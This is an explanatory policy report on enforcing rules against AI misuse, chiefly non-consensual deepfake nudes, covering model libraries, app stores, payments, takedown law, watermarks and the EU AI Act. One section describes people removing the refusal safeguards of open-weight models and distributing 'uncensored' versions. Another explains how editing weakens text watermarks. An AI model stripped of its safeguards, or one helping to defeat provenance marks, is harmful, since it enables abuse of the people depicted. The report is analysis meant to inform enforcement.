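According to a legal analysis that Klyman cites, responsible AI licences are ineffective even if copyright poses no problem. On this view, Ana has no duty to enforce the restrictions against Ben, and the developer can't sue Ben for violating them even if Ana attached them properly. The claim that the developer can't sue seems less certain, because copying a protected work outside the terms of its licence may infringe the copyright.

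No court seems to have ruled against anyone for using a downloaded model in a way that its licence forbids. In 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first LLaMA model. That dispute was about access to the model rather than its use, and no judge had to decide whether Meta owned the weights. A developer has little reason to bring a test case, because it would have to find Ben, prove which model he used and pay its lawyers, and it might still lose and find that its licence was unenforceable.

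### Removing the safeguards

People who download a model also control its safeguards. They can leave out the safety classifiers or alter the model so that it stops refusing. Researchers found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese model, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after its safety restrictions were removed.

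Most people don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because they can download one that others have already modified. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as uncensored or stripped of their safeguards.

A safeguard lasts longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers added safeguards after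 the main training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it alongside the question, for instance through a search tool.

Filtering training data is less promising against fake nudes than against biological weapons. Text about biological weapons is rare and specialised, and someone who wants to teach it to a model has to find it first. Nude pictures are easy to find, and a model can learn one person's face from a few dozen photographs.

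### Models made to imitate real people

People usually teach a model a new face with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers that adjusts its output. The result is a small add-on file that they can make on a good home computer and share.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common such models had become. They found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and four in five were LoRA add-ons. Makers often applied the tag to people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

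The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by reading their names and descriptions. They found that 1,884 of the variants on Civitai (18%) and 197 of those on Hugging Face (4%) imitated a real person. Of these models, 96% imitated women. None of the Hugging Face pages that the researchers examined mentioned consent.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, so they inferred what people used them for. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but fewer than 1% carried "nude" or "nsfw", perhaps because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and makers avoided tags that would attract attention. Download counts also don't show how many images people made, because one person can produce thousands with a single file and another may never open it.

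The study's figures on uploaders are the most useful for enforcement. All the "Celebrity" models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. About half the accounts uploaded one model each. The other 1,407 therefore uploaded about 96% of the total, and a small team could review that many accounts by hand.

At the time, Civitai's rules prohibited suggestive images of real people but not models that could make them, so a model could stay as long as the sample pictures on its page were decent. Customers often wanted the model itself. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined requests for which Civitai users offered a reward, and found that 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved LoRA add-ons, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*. Moderators who checked only pictures would have missed most of this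 trade.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as a condition of continuing talks with payment companies, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Moderators can apply this rule more easily than the old one, because they need to decide only whether a model imitates a real person, not what its users intend. But the rule also bans harmless models, such as those people use to mock politicians.

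Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) classified 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai models as imitations of real people. It points out that Civitai's ban on such models could not remove copies already on users' computers. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* soon reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models and that volunteers had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under uninformative names. More than a week later, the models were still there, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

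Hugging Face could have found many of these files. Civitai had assigned each model a digital fingerprint, and Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media's reporter a list of deleted models with their fingerprints, which the reporter used to trace the copies. A library that checked uploads against such a list would catch every unaltered copy, even if it had been renamed. People could evade the check by changing a file slightly, but they would have to change thousands of files.

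It was also unclear whether the models broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues thought they probably did, because the company prohibited content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". But 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people.

Hugging Face has a similar problem with models that lack safeguards. Its policy bans models designed to break into computers or write malicious code, but someone may remove a model's refusals for other reasons. In October 2026 the company took down a model marketed for cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions, and it did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey,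 accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but sees an obvious risk in offering the modified models to everyone. Hugging Face could at least remove every model whose description advertises a prohibited use. This would have almost no effect on honest users, though it would not stop a skilled attacker.

### The case for open models

Open-weight models also have large benefits, many of which come from the same features that make enforcement difficult. For example, a hospital can run a model on its own computers and summarise patient records without showing them to any outside company. The model's developer could monitor for misuse only if the hospital gave up the privacy that led it to choose an open model.

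Safety research also needs the weights. The researchers who found out how refusals work had to examine and change a model's internals, which outsiders cannot do with a company's chatbot. Bouchaud and Semenzin used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to classify the requests to their Spaces, so that staff would read less of the abusive material. A commercial chatbot provider might well have closed the account of anyone who sent it the same requests.

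Open models also give a few large companies less control over what everyone else may do. A business that dislikes one developer's rules on political writing can take an open model and write its own rules. Klyman notes that such models let more people help decide what counts as acceptable use. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a trade-off for the government, since measures that decentralise the AI industry may make enforcement harder.

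Defenders of open models can add that most people do not want to generate prohibited content and will follow a policy even if nobody enforces it. Klyman expects companies in particular to comply, because they fear being sued even under a licence of doubtful validity. That is probably right for a bank that uses Llama for customer service. It is much less convincing for free, anonymous image editors, given that nearly three quarters of the requests to the AI Forensics Spaces were sexual. It hardly applies to an add-on made to reproduce one woman's face without her consent. A library can delete such a file without affecting the hospital, the bank or the safety researcher.

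## What can social platforms, app stores and payment firms stop?

Removing a model from a library does not affect a nudification website that already has its own copy. But as a business, the website also needs customers who can find it, a way to charge them and a company to host its pages. A user who wants to humiliate someone also needs an audience for the picture. App stores, advertising networks, payment firms, hosting companies and social platforms provide these things, and can withdraw them without controlling the model.

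The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexualised image or video. Together they had about 40 million visitors a month. The think tank used a web analytics service to estimate how people reached the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share | Who could reduce it |
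|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Hosts and domain registrars |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Those websites |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social platforms |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

Advertising and social media account for little in the table, which probably understates their effect. People who type in an address must first have learned it somewhere, and one advertisement can lead to many later visits that count as direct. Search engines have the clearest opportunity to do more. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to nudification tools on the first page of results, often through lists of the "best" ones, while six leading chatbots refused to name any.

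### App stores

Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their stores, and both have rules against sexual content. Google's rules specifically ban apps that claim to undress people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested how well the companies enforced these rules. For *Broken Promises*, its researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They then tried the apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women, using only free features. If an app had no free features, they looked at the templates it advertised.

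Researchers found 64 apps that could show a woman naked or in very little clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times and spent $117 million on them, but these totals cover every use of the apps, many of which were general photo or video editors. Google removed 31 of the apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28, although the researchers counted 27.

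The Tech Transparency Project repeated the exercise a few months later with new accounts, testing the top ten results for each of seven search terms. *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps it found in Apple's store could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. An advertisement for such an app appeared first in three of the seven Apple searches, and Apple's suggested search terms led to nine more. Across both stores, 31 of the apps were rated as suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

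DreamFace and RemakeFace, both on the January list, were still on sale in April. They no longer produced nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini, which the watchdog counts as a violation of Google's rules. Kindroid, another app in the April results, answered that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition", and neither position depends on whether the woman agreed.

The April tests also show that a safeguard can work in an AI company's own app but not in other apps that use its model. Grok's app blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded pictures, but another app that used Grok to generate images produced a topless picture on request. The second app's developer said he had not known Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings.

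The stores may be lax because reviewers check how developers describe an app and seldom try to misuse it. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may be lax because they take a share of what these apps earn, but this seems less likely to be the main reason. At the maximum commission of 30%, the January apps would have brought the two companies about $35 million over the apps' lifetime, which is trivial for either company.

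The evidence since then fits this explanation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. The stores had evidently acted against apps that advertise undressing. Apps that don't advertise it are harder to find by keyword. *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, published by Indicator, which covers digital deception, describes tests of 155 face-swapping apps by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown. Most of the apps look like toys for making jokes, but the researchers could make fake nudes with 109 of the 155.

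Apple and Google could run the same test on every photo editor they offer, and repeat it after each major update. Developers can often fix the problem quickly. Bizo Mobile, the Polish maker of a dress-up app, acknowledged the January finding and released an Android version with stronger checks before the report came out. In May, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. Britain's Online Safety Act requires social platforms, but not app stores, to assess the risk of illegal content.

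### Advertising

Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong to stop Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI apps, from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Thubron's *Meta sues maker of Crush AI nudify app* reports that more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements appeared on Meta's platforms within two weeks, and that Joy Timeline kept posting new ones as Meta removed the old ones.

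Meta does not appear to have announced a result in its lawsuit over CrushAI, and other companies continued to advertise nudification tools on its platforms. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools in the weeks after 10 September 2025, three months after Meta sued. Indicator found more than 25,000 over the year. These counts include only the advertisements that journalists found, so they cannot show whether the total rose or fell after the lawsuit.

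Lawsuits are slow, and an advertiser can open a new page in minutes, so checking advertisements before they run should work better. Some of those that got through should have been easy to catch, because software that can recognise a known abuse image can also recognise copies of an advertisement. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures had posted the same advertisement more than 600 times, and some copies seem to have run for months.

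Sites also pay people to promote them. One claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions of up to 40% of what each new customer spends. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool over 7,000 times in about five months. Advertising rules do not apply to such posts, so a platform has to treat them as spam or block the link. Blocking the link is more effective because it works no matter how many accounts the promoters open.

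### Payment, sign-in and hosting

Nudification sites depend on well-known companies for much of their technology. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* cites Indicator's estimate that the sites' combined revenue is about $36 million a year, excluding sales through the messaging app Telegram. That averages a little over $400,000 a site, although the largest sites probably earn most of the total.

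The effect of withdrawing service depends on the company. If Google disabled its sign-in button on a site, users would have to create a password, and the site would look less respectable. Some users would give up, but the site would still work. Cloudflare matters more because it speeds up and protects 104 of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied, so its withdrawal could disrupt over half of them at once. But operators build these sites so that they can move to another provider quickly, and the think tank concludes that providers would have to act together and keep doing so.

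Operators also run many sites each. Among the 28 sites it examined most closely, the think tank found at least 12 groups whose shared icons pointed to a common operator. It also found links through network addresses and support emails. A host that closes one site could use the same clues to find the operator's other sites. Otherwise the operator can send customers to one of those.

Payment firms can put strong pressure on a company that has other business to lose. Civitai banned models of real people to continue its talks with payment companies, because it had a large ordinary business to protect. A site that sells only fake nudes has no such business and can look for another way to collect money.

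The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on the 28 sites and found that some offer a card checkout but send the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for card companies to identify what the customer is buying. One site with more than a million visitors a month accepts 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruits "dealers", who take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App and pass it on. The site advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for dealers.

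At least four of the sites accept Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google therefore process some of the money for products that their own rules forbid. They could not easily block purchases of Stars, which also pay for harmless things, but they could press Telegram to stop nudification bots from accepting Stars.

Payment controls make the business less profitable even when it finds workarounds. Dealers presumably take a cut, and some customers will not buy cryptocurrency to satisfy a passing curiosity. The controls probably deter casual users most, including teenagers without their own bank cards.

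### Recognising known images

Platforms can use hash matching to stop people from sharing copies of an existing picture. A hash, or fingerprint, of the file's exact data would change if someone altered a single pixel, so platforms often use a perceptual hash, which describes what the picture looks like. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, producing a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros. If two strings differ in only a few places, the software treats the pictures as copies, even if someone has resized one of them. Allowing more differences catches more heavily edited copies but also produces more false matches.

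StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets victims add a picture's fingerprint to such a list without showing anyone the picture. The victim's phone or computer creates the fingerprint and sends only that to the list. Participating platforms can then block the picture, even if nobody has posted it yet.

Fingerprinting works for synthetic images as well as real ones, but the victim must have a copy. Suppose a harasser uses a nudification tool to make 20 fakes from one holiday photograph and sends the victim one. She can fingerprint that one, but the other 19 may not match it because they may show different bodies and poses. She also can't fingerprint fakes she doesn't know exist. A classifier that detects nudity could flag all 20, but it could also flag nude pictures that adult models posted willingly.

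The British media regulator Ofcom decided in May 2026 to add hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) mentions victims' fear that an image might resurface online, which is the problem hash matching handles best. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme and gave platforms until the 30th to adopt hash matching or prove that they had something equally effective. Companies that breach their legal duties can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) extends the measure to large general search engines.

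Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* describes matching as a way to detect an image so that the platform can then judge whether it is illegal. The platform's review matters because StopNCII never sees the pictures. Without that review, someone could fingerprint a politician's embarrassing but lawful photograph and have it blocked across several platforms.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

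The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images when victims report them, but does not require them to search for such images. The person in the picture, or someone she authorises, must send a signed request that helps the platform find the picture, states a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication, and includes contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The duty covers websites and apps that mainly carry what their users post, and those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, but not email.

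The word "identical" makes this duty narrower than Ofcom's measure, which also aims to catch similar versions. In the example of the 20 fakes, the victim would have to find and report each one.

The Act's text gives a victim no right to sue a platform that ignores her removal request, though accounts of the Act disagree about this. It makes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, responsible for enforcing the removal duty and does not mention private lawsuits. If a platform does nothing, she can complain to the FTC, which may not act. She can receive compensation under the Act's criminal provisions, but only if a court convicts the person who published the picture.

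The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that leave images up or offer no way to request removal. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency then threatened a dozen sites with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged victims to report missed deadlines. The agency has apparently not yet announced a case against any platform.

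The warnings to nudification sites may achieve little even if the sites obey. A removal process helps when a picture is displayed publicly, but these sites mostly make pictures for a customer to download, and the victim seldom knows which site made the picture. An operator could also argue that it does not "publish" or "host" anything. Collecting a fine may be even harder. For example, one of the busiest sites is registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service specify Estonian law.

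### Does fast removal invite false complaints?

ModernAction's *Understanding S.146*, a campaign website's summary of the Act, warns that people could use fraudulent requests to silence critics or remove legitimate content. The Act gives platforms good reason to comply without checking requests closely. A platform is not liable for removing a picture in good faith because its publication appears unlawful, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, but it risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves one up.

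If a removal request has a 1% chance of being valid and the FTC pursues one in every 100 violations, the expected penalty for ignoring the request is 0.01 × 0.01 × $53,088, or about $5.31. Most platforms earn less than that from a single picture, and having an employee investigate would cost more. A platform that thinks only about money will therefore remove almost anything people report.

Supporters of a short deadline can reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture is a much less serious mistake than leaving up an intimate image, because a platform can restore the picture after a few days but can't retrieve an intimate image that people have already copied. The duty also applies only to intimate images, so a request to remove a critical article or an ordinary photograph is invalid on its face. The FTC may penalise only a failure to "reasonably comply", which should partly protect a platform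 that checks a request honestly but gets it wrong.

This reply is convincing for most political criticism, which rarely involves nudity. It is weaker for adult performers, artists and journalists, who sometimes publish nude images lawfully. The Act's criminal offence does not apply to matters of public concern, but the removal section lacks that exception. The section also sets no penalty for false requests and does not require platforms to notify the person who posted the image. The FTC's complaints website collects reports of images that platforms failed to remove, so the agency will learn much less about images they removed wrongly.

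Congress could fix much of this without extending the deadline. It could require platforms, after removing a picture, to notify the person who posted it and consider any objection. It could also penalise people who knowingly make false requests, as US copyright law already does. Genuine victims would lose almost nothing, because the picture would stay down while the platform considered the objection.

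### Private messages and home computers

Ofcom considers instant messaging and adult sites particularly high-risk for intimate image abuse. When a messaging service encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, its servers cannot compare the pictures with a list of known abuse images. The check would have to run on people's phones before they send anything, which means inspecting everyone's private photographs. A removal duty also helps little, because the victim usually cannot see the group chat where others are sharing her picture and so cannot tell the platform where it is.

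On Telegram, much of the activity is public. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 36 nudification bots there, and two public channels for fake nudes with about 74,000 members each. Telegram can close these, but bots often post in advance where users should go if Telegram removes the bot.

Platforms, app stores and payment firms have the least influence over people who make fake nudes on their own computers. Users of the message board 4chan share step-by-step guides to downloading and running free image models. When someone uses these models, payment firms have no payment to block and app stores have no app to remove. If a pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate this way and shows it to others on a phone, the school may be the first institution able to act.

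## Can people be made to disclose that they used AI?

A disclosure rule usually allows people to use AI as long as they tell the people who see the result. Under such a rule, a campaign may make an advertisement with AI, a magazine may print a synthetic picture and a student may get help with an essay. Labels don't help when the content itself is harmful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) point out that labelling an illegal image does not make it legal.

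Breaches of disclosure rules are hard to notice. A person who reads such an article may never suspect that AI wrote it, whereas a woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows that someone has wronged her.

### Political advertising

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks US election advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024. Rogelberg reports $137 million, and Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives a later total of $187 million. AI-made ads were still a small part of campaign spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026)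 counts about $463 million of advertising for the two parties' Senate candidates in two weeks.

The 220 videos use AI in very different ways. Some campaigns used it to replace stock footage of things like a handshake. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue on God and gender. Voters need a label much more on an advertisement like Paxton's than on one with an AI-generated handshake.

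The true share of AI advertisements without a disclosure is probably above 70%. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and looked for AI visuals themselves. The disclaimer search misses undisclosed advertisements, so they are counted only if someone notices them. In that September count, 69% of 164 advertisements had no disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the spending. Sponsors spent an average of about $550,000 on each undisclosed advertisement and $350,000 on each disclosed one.

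Many of these campaigns probably broke no law, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that 28 states have laws on AI in political advertisements, most of which require disclosure rather than ban the practice. FiftyPlusOne (2026) counts at least 29. A 2025 Texas bill that would have required disclosure in advertisements like Paxton's did not become law (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Some campaigns disclose voluntarily, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026).

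Even where the law requires disclosure, officials may enforce it too late to help voters. Oregon has had such a law for two years, and OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, describes the investigation of Jonathan Lockwood as a test case. Lockwood posted a series of AI videos while running in a Republican primary for Congress. By July he had lost and the state was still investigating, so a penalty could influence only future candidates.

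Platforms can act before an advertisement appears by refusing to run it. In 2024, Meta required advertisers to disclose the use of AI in advertisements about politics or social issues, and TikTok labelled some AI content automatically, according to PolitiFact. Meta's rule works well with honest advertisers, but Meta can enforce it against dishonest ones only if it has its own way to recognise AI content.

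A label may also help voters less than its supporters hope. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise that an advertisement was made with AI. He also worries that some voters will stop believing anything.

### How provenance marks work

Provenance marks are watermarks or signed records showing that someone made or altered content with AI. They let software recognise AI content even if the person who posts it says nothing.

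A company's image generator can attach a signed record to each picture file it produces. The record labels the picture as AI-made and includes a fingerprint computed from the picture, and both are signed with the company's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the record, and a forger cannot sign a new record in the company's name without the secret key. The main standard for such records is C2PA, which camera makers and editing software can also use. But the record is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot does not copy it.

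An image generator watermarks a picture by slightly changing its pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can recognise. Google's version is called SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies working with Google on AI transparency.

Text has no pixels to alter, so a text watermark changes how often certain words appear. Suppose a developer secretly puts half of all words on a "green" list. Ordinary writing then contains about 50% green words. Whenever several words would fit, the software nudges the model towards a green one, such as "big" instead of "large", until about 70% of its words are green. Nobody could detect this in ten words, because ordinary writing would contain at least seven green words about 17% of the time. In 200 words, however, ordinary writing has about 100 green words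 and the watermarked text has 140. If *n* is the number of words and *G* the number of green ones, the detector calculates

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2),

which compares the surplus of green words with the variation that chance usually produces. Here *z* is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Chance would produce a score that high in fewer than one in ten million passages.

If a student replaces half of the words, the 100 remaining words include 70 green ones and the 100 new words include about 50, so the total falls to 120 and *z* to 2.8. A university that treated that score as proof would wrongly accuse about 25 of every 10,000 honest students, whose writing would reach it by chance. The watermark can remain detectable after more editing in a longer text. In an 800-word essay edited the same way, *z* would again be about 5.7.

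A rival could discover a fixed list by counting words in the model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) therefore proposes a list that depends on the preceding word. This makes the list harder to discover, but replacing one word also disrupts the check on the next. The method also needs the model to have a choice of words, which it seldom has when stating a date or writing a line of code.

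| Mark | What copying does | What editing does |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record attached to a file | A screenshot leaves it behind, and a website may strip it | Breaks the match, unless the editing program signs a new record |
| Watermark in an image | Usually survives a screenshot | Usually survives resizing, but heavy changes may destroy it |
| Statistical watermark in text | Survives copying and pasting | Weakens with each changed word, and translation usually destroys it |

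All three methods fail if the developer doesn't use them. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often turn the marking off. A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person made the content, although a valid mark is good evidence that it came from AI.

### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers, which offer AI systems under their own names, and deployers, which use them professionally.

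| Who | Duty | Applies from | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Design it to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | It is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, sound or video | Mark the output so that software can read the mark, and offer a way to detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar or colours |
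| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Label it so that people can see or hear the label | 2 August 2026 | A less intrusive label for evident art, satire or fiction |
| Deployer that publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose it | 2 August 2026 | A person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. A realistic video of a person who never existed can count, because such a person could plausibly exist, but a video of an elephant driving a car does not. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says this extends the Act's definition considerably. Under these rules, a European campaign that copied Paxton's advertisement would have to label it. The campaign could argue that the video was obviously satire, but it would still need some kind of label. If the video mixed satire with information, the ordinary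 rule would apply.

The exception for text is much wider. A newspaper can have AI write an article about an election and publish it without a label, as long as an editor properly reviews it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. A superficial grammar check is not enough. The duty to label therefore falls mainly on websites that publish unreviewed AI articles, and these sites seem the least likely to label them.

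Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require people to label AI content when they use AI for purely personal purposes. It does not cover a pupil who makes a fake video of a teacher for friends, although other laws may apply. It also does not cover a student who submits an AI-written essay, so schools have to write and enforce their own rules.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum would be €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion, but €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million.

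The Act doesn't specify how to mark content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts and published in June 2026, sets out methods for companies that choose to sign it. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, signatories must use both a signed record and an invisible watermark, and let the public check content for free. They must also keep existing marks on files that users upload, where technically feasible, and forbid users from deliberately removing marks. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC thinks no other technology fits the code's description of the signed record.

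The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. The code combines several methods because, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has found no single technique that currently meets its standards. Companies can also keep fingerprints of the images or logs of the text they generate, but the law firm PLMJ describes these as supplements that do not satisfy Article 50 on their own.

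Checking is also slow. According to IPTC, fact-checkers have to upload an image to each provider's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal to each file that shows which detector to use.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission (2026)). Companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate. Signatories have promised to follow the code, but there is little evidence yet of how well they do. The extra time for older systems ran out only on 2 December (Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement will depend partly on whether member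 states give their national authorities enough resources.

### Platforms that remove or ignore the marks

Article 50 does not require platforms that merely distribute other people's content to preserve the marks on AI-generated images. The Commission says these platforms are not deployers, though they are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks. This is a large gap, because even if OpenAI marked every picture properly, a social network could remove the marks on upload without breaching the article. The EU's Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and preserving marks is one way to do that.

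Audits done before the new duties began suggest encouragement was not enough. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. In a larger test the same year, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

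Platforms often discard the data attached to uploaded files when they compress them, partly because a photograph's data can reveal where it was taken. Deleting the location is a sensible way to protect privacy, but a platform can do that and still keep the statement that AI made the picture. Reading a signed record is much easier than judging whether a picture looks artificial, so platforms have little excuse for not showing one that came with the file.

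Partial labelling can also mislead people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 90 of those (30%). Then 210 of the 910 unlabelled pictures, nearly one in four, are AI-made. A user who has learned to look for labels may trust all 910.

### Detectors and student writing

Most AI-written essays carry no watermark that a teacher can check, so many universities have used detectors that judge the writing itself. Early detectors relied heavily on how predictable the words were, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often choose likely words too. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made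 very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren.

The best detectors have improved greatly since 2023. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared commercial and open-source tools on several kinds of human and AI passages. The best tool, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, in medium-length and long passages. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged so much human writing that it was unsuitable for serious use. A university therefore can't cite Pangram's results to defend a weaker detector, and critics shouldn't use figures from 2023 to condemn every detector.

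An AI detector with a small error rate can still wrongly flag many papers when most students are honest and a university checks everyone. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and at the company's stated false positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

An accusation can harm a student even if the university later withdraws it. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all the cases. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, and her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector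 in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

Even a correct AI detection result doesn't show whether the student had permission to use AI, so it can justify a conversation with the student but shouldn't be enough for a penalty.

Some universities have changed their assessments instead. The University of Sydney separates supervised assessments, in which it can control AI use, from open ones, in which students may generally use AI if they acknowledge it. Some teachers check a document's draft history or ask students to explain their work aloud. These methods test what a student understands, but they take time. Ten-minute interviews with a class of 200 would take more than 33 hours. Students can also fake a draft history by slowly retyping an AI answer.

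### Why people hide their use of AI

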